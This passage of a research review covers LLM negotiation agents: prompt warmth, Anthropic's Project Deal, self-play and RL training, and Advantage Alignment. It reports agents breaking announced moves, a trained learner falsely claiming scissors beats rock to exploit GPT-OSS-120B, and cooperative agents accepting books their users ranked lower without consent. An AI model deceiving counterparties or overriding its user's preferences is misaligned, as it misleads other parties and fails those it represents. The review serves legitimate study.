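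Whether an aggressive agent gains more than a warm one depends on how often each closes a deal. In an invented example, a warm agent closes 95 per cent of its negotiations and gets 45 per cent of the surplus in each deal, for an average of about 43 per cent per negotiation. An aggressive agent that gets 60 per cent in each deal does better only if it closes more than about 71 per cent of its negotiations.

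One agent in the competition, The Art of the Deal, had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, so it also struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 did well with a more calculating warmth. Its instructions were to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal.

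These results are correlations between prompts and outcomes. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written clearer ones, and the statistical model included only warmth and dominance. All the agents in the early version ran on GPT-4o Mini, which closed barely half of the possible deals in Zhang and colleagues' haggling test. The standard instructions also reminded each agent that it could walk away. Agents running on another model, or without that reminder, might tolerate more aggression.

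### When firmness pays

Hard bargaining works better against a partner with no good alternative to a deal. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind the competition, says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is cold or disrespectful.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) shows how much alternatives can matter in a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers negotiated prices in parallel. A matching procedure then paired them, with each shipper preferring the cheapest carrier it had agreed a price with. A carrier could therefore reach an agreement and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

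One carrier agent, which had learned to bargain only in isolated negotiations, earned more than each of the eight rival designs when carriers were scarce. Its match rate fell from 62 to 16 per cent when shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, although its policy was the same. The experiment did not directly vary how firmly the agent bargained, so it shows how competition affected one policy, not that high demands are penalised in general.

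In the repeated demand game, neither player can leave for a new partner, so the weaker side can respond to a greedy partner only through its own demands. Demanding more than half benefits a player only if the partner gives in soon enough.

### The model, the instructions and the person represented

When agents bargain for people, a better model may give one person an advantage that the other never notices. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 employees who wanted to buy and sell personal belongings. Claude interviewed each employee, and Claude agents then traded for them without asking for approval. In the market where employees went on to exchange the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

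Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. An item would sell for about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus, a considerable difference when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

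Anthropic cautions that the completed trades were not a random sample. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate its skill at haggling. Opus users also made about two more deals each than Haiku users.

Instructions had less effect. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also stated higher asking prices in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant benefit. Buyers with aggressive agents did not pay less either. These results are consistent with the competition's, because all the agents there used the same model and only their prompts could make them differ systematically. The contestants also tested and revised full negotiation strategies, whereas Project Deal's instructions came from interviews of under ten minutes.

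People with the weaker model hardly seemed to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, people rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Someone who judges a single sale sees the price but not what another agent would have got. The evidence from comparisons of whole markets is less clear. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance, but some of them may have noticed the disadvantage.

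In Project Swap, the later experiment in which Claude agents traded books, agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, according to the Chinese news report *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026). Some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. This may be good for the group, but the user gets a book they wanted less and may not have agreed to that.

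The agents also had little information about how much their users valued the books they were giving up. After a short chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its user's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to this missing information rather than to poor trading. A user can therefore get a bad result even if no other agent exploited theirs.

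### Whether the losing side can learn

An agent that saw it was losing could try holding out in later rounds, but few of these experiments allowed this. Bianchi and colleagues, Cosentino and colleagues, and Vaccaro and colleagues studied single negotiations, so an agent could respond to earlier offers but could not apply what it learned to a later negotiation. The contestants in the competition could revise their prompts after a trial stage, so people did some of the learning. In Project Deal, the four markets ran at the same time, so no agent could use the results of one in another. Qian and colleagues' players saw the history of all nine proposals but never faced a different type of agent.

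*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did give the losing side a full record, though not in a division game. Groups of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent made a private plan, announced a move and was then free to keep to it or not. Afterwards the agents saw everyone's announcements, moves and payoffs, and rated how much they trusted each other. The program included these ratings in the next round's prompt.

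When Shi and colleagues mixed GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, some models treated announcements as commitments while others treated them as empty talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, even though the agents could see who had broken a promise.

GPT-5.2 may have learned to exploit its partners in the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone loses unless at least one player makes a sacrifice. When five copies of the model played it, the rate at which they broke their announcements rose from 10 per cent in the first round to between 33 and 38 per cent by the fifth. Shi and colleagues suggest that the copies learned to leave the sacrifice to others. But breaking an announcement can also benefit the whole group. In a game about sharing a restaurant bill, copies of Llama did this by announcing that they would order the expensive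 meal and then ordering the cheap one.

A lasting payoff gap also doesn't prove that the losing side learned nothing. In the ten-round example, the partner who steps down to 30 has correctly learned that A leaves 30 tokens, and that asking for more in any one round would earn it nothing. But it gave way before a third collision, so it never learned whether A would have backed down after one. If A would have dropped to 50 in round four, holding out would have earned the partner 350 tokens instead of 240, but even a perfect memory of the game it played wouldn't reveal that.

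Other agents can learn to take advantage of such habits, and researchers have already trained one that exploits OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

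## What training by self-play and AI feedback does to demands

An agent can learn to bargain harder from advice in its prompt, which helps only while the advice stays there, or from training, which changes its weights and so affects how it plays every later game. Advice takes less compute, and researchers working with the models of 2023 started with it.

### Advice between games

Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, had two models haggle over a balloon while a third coached one of them:

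1. The seller opens at $20 and the buyer at $10. The experimenters fixed both openings, so any sensible deal falls in between.
2. The two haggle until they agree or give up, and a fourth model reads the conversation to judge which has happened.
3. A critic, which is a copy of the model it advises, reads that player's games so far and makes three suggestions, such as stressing how rare the balloon is.
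4. The pair haggles again. The advised player now has its earlier games and the advice in its prompt, while its rival, always GPT-3.5 Turbo, starts with no history.

For comparison, Fu and colleagues also wrote ten tips themselves and gave the seller three of them at random. The average prices over 500 games were:

| Seller | Before advice | After the critic's advice | After three random tips |
|---|---|---|---|
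| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $16.26 | $17.03 | $16.83 |
| Claude Instant | $14.74 | $15.98 | $16.33 |
| Claude v1.3 | $15.40 | $16.98 | $16.89 |

Both kinds of advice raised the price by about $1.20 on average. The random tips were not based on anything that had happened in the game, so the critic's reading of the conversation seems to have added little. Some of the gain may come from the seller trying to beat its earlier price, rather than from the advice. In one printed game, a Claude Instant seller that had settled for $16 acknowledged the critic's suggestions, said it would now try to get more than $16, and then got $17. Fu and colleagues don't report a second game without advice, which would have shown how much that goal alone raises the price.

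Buyers were harder to improve. After advice, the two weaker models lowered the average price they paid by only $0.20 and $0.50, while Claude v1.3 lowered it by $1.20 and GPT-4 by $3.00.

Over five consecutive games, GPT-4 kept improving, while the other models mostly levelled off after one to three games. The sellers also closed fewer deals as their prices rose, so they did not necessarily earn more. If the balloon had cost the seller $10, raising the price from $16 to $17 would increase the profit per sale from $6 to $7. The seller would earn more only if it kept at least 86 per cent of its sales.

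Although the paper's title includes "self-play", the study did not update any model's weights, and the rival was often a different model. The rival also had no memory of earlier games, so it could not punish a seller for demanding too much in them. The results show how far one side can push a partner without a memory, but they provide little evidence about the split that two learning partners would reach.

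### A score the buyer can calculate

In February 2026, Oh and colleagues replaced general advice with a formula. Their measure, MERIT, scores a purchase from the buyer's side:

score = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price movement + 1.10 × match

- The surplus share is (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost).
- The price movement is (seller's first price − price) / (seller's first price − seller's cost).
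- The match measures how closely the description of the item bought resembles that of the item wanted, with 1 for the same item.

The weights come from a survey in which 180 people compared pairs of negotiations and chose the better one in each pair. The formula predicted their choices with an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

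A buyer guided by MERIT has to estimate the seller's cost, which it can't see. In one example, a Gemini 1.5 Pro buyer had a limit of $500, and the seller first asked for $550. The buyer guessed from the seller's concession that the cost was about $400, and calculated that a price of $450 would give it half of the surplus and two thirds of the possible price reduction. With the right item, that deal would score about 2.2 out of 3. Without the formula, the same model reasoned more vaguely, planning to feign disinterest and see if the seller would lower the price.

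The guidance raised average scores for both older and newer models, but apparently for different reasons. The table covers markets with a single product. The last column is the score divided by the deal rate. This assumes that a failed negotiation scores zero, which is consistent with the published figures.

| Buyers and seller | Prompt | Average score | Deal rate | Score per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
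| Five older buyers, Gemini 1.5 Pro seller | Ordinary | 1.16 | 77% | 1.51 |
| Five older buyers, Gemini 1.5 Pro seller | With MERIT | 1.58 | 99% | 1.59 |
| Six newer buyers, DeepSeek-V3.2 seller | Ordinary | 1.58 | 96% | 1.64 |
| Six newer buyers, DeepSeek-V3.2 seller | With MERIT | 1.75 | 97% | 1.81 |

The older buyers gained mainly by closing more deals. The newer buyers already closed nearly all of theirs, so they gained by getting better terms.

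A much more stubborn bargaining method got even better terms. When a program raised the newer buyers' offers linearly from half their budget to all of it, they scored about 2.75 per deal but closed only 36 per cent of deals, for an average score of 1.00 across all negotiations.

Scoring buyers by the formula they were told to use favors the method, though a separate judge model also preferred the guided negotiations. The experiments improved only the buyer and gave the seller no comparable help.

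Oh and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b on negotiations that people had preferred. Its deal rate rose from 65 to 93 per cent in markets with several products, but its score hardly changed in markets with a single product.

### Copies that learn from their own games

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5 produce its own training examples by playing copies of itself. In their game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private point values for the items and can score at most 10. After talking, each privately submits a list of what it will take, and both score zero unless the lists add up to exactly the items available. This rule is stricter than that of the Nash demand game, where demands fail only if they add up to more than is available.

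Training ran for ten cycles. In each cycle, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the program kept a player's side of a conversation if that player scored above the average. It then fine-tuned the model on the sides it had kept. A player's reward was its own points plus λ times its partner's points, with λ set to 0 for self-interest, 1 for full cooperation and −1 for strict competition.

| Reward | Score with a copy | Agreement with a copy | Score with people |
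|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Both players' points | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 4.6 → 11.6 |

For self-interested copies, almost all the improvement came from agreeing more often. They scored about 6 points per agreement both before and after training, calculated by dividing the score by the agreement rate. Liao and colleagues likewise conclude that the model learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, and did not become a better strategist. For cooperative copies, the agreements themselves also seem to have improved, from about 10 points each to 13.

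The filter, which passes only above-average scores, may explain why training first taught the model to reach agreements. When the average score is 0.4, any agreement worth a point or more passes. Once the average reaches 5.8, a player who gets 8 points passes but a partner who gets 4 does not, so the model would imitate only the higher scorer. Longer training could have made the model greedier, but scores levelled off or fell after ten cycles, and Liao and colleagues report no results beyond that point.

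Under strict competition, the copies developed a convention in which each submitted a list of what the *other* player should receive. Two copies that both do this can agree because their lists still add up, but the deal fails if only one switches to the normal meaning and lists its own share. The convention did not work with other players. In preliminary games with people, the model failed to reach agreement about 95 per cent of the time, and it did not improve against GPT-4 either. Agreement between copies can therefore rise because they share a convention that other players do not use.

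### Ten coins and the proportional rule

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues changed the weights in repeated division games. Their study, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, appeared in November 2025, with a revision in 2026. One of its games is the division of hats, books and balls described earlier, in which players who claim too much share the items in proportion to their claims. Under this proportional rule, if A claims a of q items and B claims b, A receives

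q × a / max(q, a + b)

When the claims fit, the denominator is q and A gets exactly a.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced the rule for small neural networks so that every negotiation would produce a reward. The maximum in the denominator makes the size of the claims matter. Without it, claims of 1 and 1 would have the same result as claims of 5 and 5.

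In Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other agent values each at 1 point. Each sends one message, and then both submit their claims at the same time. Before the next round, both see the hands and the claims.

If both players claim all ten coins, each receives 10 × 10 / 20 = 5. The high-value player earns 50 points and the other earns 5, for a mean of 27.5. If only the high-value player claims the coins, it earns 100 and the other earns nothing, for a mean of 50. An even split also yields 50 and 5, so it wastes as many points as when both players claim everything.

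A low-value player who claims ten coins instead of none gains 5 points and makes its partner lose 50. Each agent can expect to hold the winning hand half the time, so both do much better over many rounds if the low-value player always claims nothing. But each has to trust the other to do the same when the hands change. The game resembles the prisoner's dilemma because claiming everything is the best choice in any single round.

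### Rewarding each agent for its own score

In reinforcement learning, a program scores what a model does and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A score counts as high relative to a baseline. In Trust-and-Split, an agent that happens to receive winning hands scores well however it plays.

Piche and colleagues therefore had the agents play a group of complete games with the same random hands. For each round, the program adds up an agent's points from that round to the end of the game, giving later points somewhat less weight. It then subtracts the same agent's average total in the group's other games to get the advantage. If the totals in four games are 50, 30, 20 and 40, the last three average 30, so the first game has an advantage of 50 − 30 = +20. Training makes the agent's words in that round more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely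 if it is negative.

The researchers first had each agent play copies of itself and rewarded it only for its own points. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on Trust-and-Split, an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and the game with hats, books and balls. Every family ended up greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models began by scoring more than the payoff for constant defection, but fell to it during training. In the two division games, the Qwen models briefly scored higher than greedy play would before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models became greedy without that brief improvement. The agents in Trust-and-Split continued to report their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins.

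Duque and colleagues had seen the same outcome with small networks. Training on human text might have prevented it in language models, which often reciprocate cooperation before further training, but they lost that habit. A known final round doesn't seem to be the cause either, because Piche and colleagues found no difference when they randomly varied the length of the games.

One remedy is to reward both agents for their combined points. This produced near-perfect cooperators, which averaged 49.9 points per round with each other but only 17.5 against the greedy agents, who got 50.6. A player who claims ten coins with the winning hand and none otherwise should average 25 against someone who always claims ten. The cooperators fell short of that, so they probably claimed too little even when the coins were worth more to them.

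### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate with cooperators and resist greedy partners. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. The method assumes that the partner is learning to increase its own score and is more likely to choose moves it expects to score higher. An agent can therefore influence its partner by rewarding its helpful moves and punishing its harmful ones.

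The method builds this idea into the number that training uses. Write A₁(t) for the agent's advantage in round t and A₂(t) for its partner's. Ordinary training uses A₁(t) alone. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + β γ A₂(t) × [γ A₁(t−1) + γ² A₁(t−2) + …]

The bracket adds up how well the agent did in earlier rounds. Since γ is slightly below 1, recent rounds count most. β sets the strength of the added term. The signs produce four cases:

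| The agent's earlier rounds | Effect of its current move on the partner | Effect of the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Went well | Helps | Makes the move more likely |
| Went well | Harms | Makes the move less likely |
| Went badly | Helps | Makes the move less likely |
| Went badly | Harms | Makes the move more likely |

For example, an agent with a losing hand might claim all ten coins, gaining 5 points while its partner loses 50. Training in this game divides points by 100 and sets β to 2 and γ to 0.96. If these scaled points are the advantages, ordinary training uses only the agent's +0.05 and encourages the claim. With one earlier round in which the agent's advantage was +0.5, the new term is 2 × 0.96 × (−0.5) × (0.96 × 0.5) = −0.46, so the total is −0.41 and training discourages the claim. If the earlier advantage had been −0.5, the total would be +0.51 and training would strongly encourage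 the claim, so the agent learns to be greedy after bad rounds and generous after good ones.

To keep the agents from adapting only to their latest copies, Piche and colleagues had them play an older version half of the time. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B eight times from different random starting points. The average points per round in Trust-and-Split were:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
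|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The new agents lost little to greedy ones and cooperated with each other most of the time. In one published transcript, a new agent answered a greedy claim with one of its own, then returned to cooperating two rounds later, after its partner had. In the game with three kinds of items, where greedy pairs average 82.5 points, the new agents averaged 109.8 with each other, about 86 per cent of the maximum.

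These averages combine training runs with different outcomes. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in full greed. If those two earned 27.5 with their own copies, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50.

The same two runs may explain why the method seems to take advantage of cooperators. If those two did as well against cooperators as the ordinary greedy agents, the other six earned about 43 points and left their partners about 44. An agent has little reason to be generous to a cooperator that never retaliates, and the game with three kinds of items gives clearer evidence of exploitation. The new agents got 134 points in that game to the cooperators' 103, and the same correction still leaves a gap of about 17.

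When trained without the added term, agents turned greedy in every run of all three games. Without older opponents, they turned greedy in the game with three kinds of items but not in Trust-and-Split, where the group baseline mattered most. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two division games.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. If β is too small, agents turn greedy; if it is too large, an agent can increase the added term by doing badly itself. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3 7B, a model from a different family, all three runs broke down after about 400 training steps and the model began to produce malformed text. Separate tuning might have prevented this, but so far the method has succeeded only with Qwen 2.5. Training also requires the partner's advantages,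 which a company could calculate for two copies of its own agent but not easily for a competitor's. The agent doesn't need them after training.

### Practising against a fixed partner

The greedy agents above learned alongside their partners. Piche and colleagues also trained an agent against a partner with fixed weights, which is closer to a company training its agent against a rival's public model.

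The learner was Qwen 2.5 7B and the partner was GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly. The learner did badly at first but began to win after about 50 training steps. The gap in points then kept growing, and GPT-OSS-120B earned less than it had at the start. The researchers repeated this three times.

Printed conversations show one of the tricks. When the learner held scissors and its partner, GPT-OSS-120B, held rock, the learner sometimes falsely said that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and its reasoning covered only the arithmetic, not whether the statement was true. The learner found the trick in training because using it increased the learner's reward, whereas contestants in the negotiation competition wrote their tricks into prompts. GPT-5 Nano accepted a similar claim after about 150 steps, though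 only one run tested this.

A weakness that one opponent finds after many practice games may do little harm against opponents who haven't practised. Both exploited models also ran at low reasoning effort, and both date from 2025. Still, the learner had about a seventeenth as many weights as GPT-OSS-120B, so size alone does not protect a model from exploitation.

When the researchers trained new agents in the same way against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, the new agents learned to cooperate. The fixed agents retaliated against greedy claims, and cooperation earned more.

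### If excessive claims ended in an impasse

These results don't establish that training for self-interest leads to impasse, because the proportional rule makes impasse impossible. The table compares it with the Nash demand game for ten coins:

| Claims by A and B | Coins under the proportional rule | Coins in the demand game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| 10 and 5 | 6.7 and 3.3 | 0 and 0 |
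| 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |

Under the proportional rule, a player who raises its claim always gets more coins. Excessive claims waste value only because some coins go to the player who values them less. In the demand game, a player who raises its claim from 5 to 10 while its partner still claims 5 gets nothing, so the same training could just as well teach restraint.

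The proportional rule also makes learning easier, which is one reason the researchers chose it. If two agents in the demand game always claimed all ten coins, every game in a group would score zero, so every advantage would be zero and training would have nothing to reinforce. Both agents would have to happen to lower their claims in the same game.

Experiments with single negotiations show what training does to demands when a deal can fail. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen3 30B buyer against a fixed copy of the same model. The reward was the buyer's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. Its demands went through four phases in 60 training iterations:

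1. In the first 12 iterations, the buyer learned to open with much lower prices.
2. Between iterations 12 and 20, its offers were so low that the seller kept walking away, and the deal rate reached its lowest point.
3. Over the next ten iterations, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and deals recovered.
4. From iteration 30, its openings fell again, but this time it still closed about 90 per cent of deals.

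Failed negotiations thus led the buyer to moderate its demands for a while, until it learned to bargain hard without losing the seller. In a test with new products, the trained buyer closed 92 per cent of possible deals, up from 73 per cent before training, and took 84 per cent of the surplus in them, up from 24 per cent. With a budget of $56 for one product, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then called $30 its best offer, which the seller accepted. The untrained model had opened at $50 and paid $56.

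Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. The buyer may also have learned how much this particular seller would concede. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had not trained against, it reached a deal 75 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. But the trained buyer earned more than twice as much on average, 0.41 compared with 0.18.

The reward that training assigns to an impasse affects which demands earn more on average. Suppose a modest demand always succeeds and earns 0.4, while a greedy one earns 0.8 if it succeeds. If the reward for no deal is zero, the greedy demand earns more on average when it succeeds more than half of the time. If there is a penalty of 0.3 for no deal, it has to succeed more than about 64 per cent of the time.

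Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, used that penalty to train sellers built on Google's Gemma 4, which negotiated contracts with seven to ten terms. Training still made the two larger sellers more demanding. At the higher of two learning rates, the largest seller proposed specific terms in its first message in almost every game, up from 26 per cent of games before training. Its opening terms were worth 0.76 to it on a scale from 0 to 1, and the final deals were worth about 0.13 less.

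The share of the seller's gain that came at the buyer's expense varied with the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. For the largest seller, the buyer's loss equalled 93 per cent of the seller's gain at the lower rate and 48 per cent at the higher one. The two sides' combined gains rose clearly only at the higher rate, so training for one side's score can sometimes create value as well as transfer it from the other side.

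Other studies found firmer language after training and a tension between closing deals and winning a larger share of the surplus. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that small models trained with its *SocialRL* method became more selective about conceding. After reinforcement learning, 13.3 per cent of their messages in one price-haggling game contained phrases such as "final offer" or "firm limit". In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on examples, which about doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then raised the deal rate again but lost some of the extra surplus, an effect the researchers attribute to how they had set the reward.
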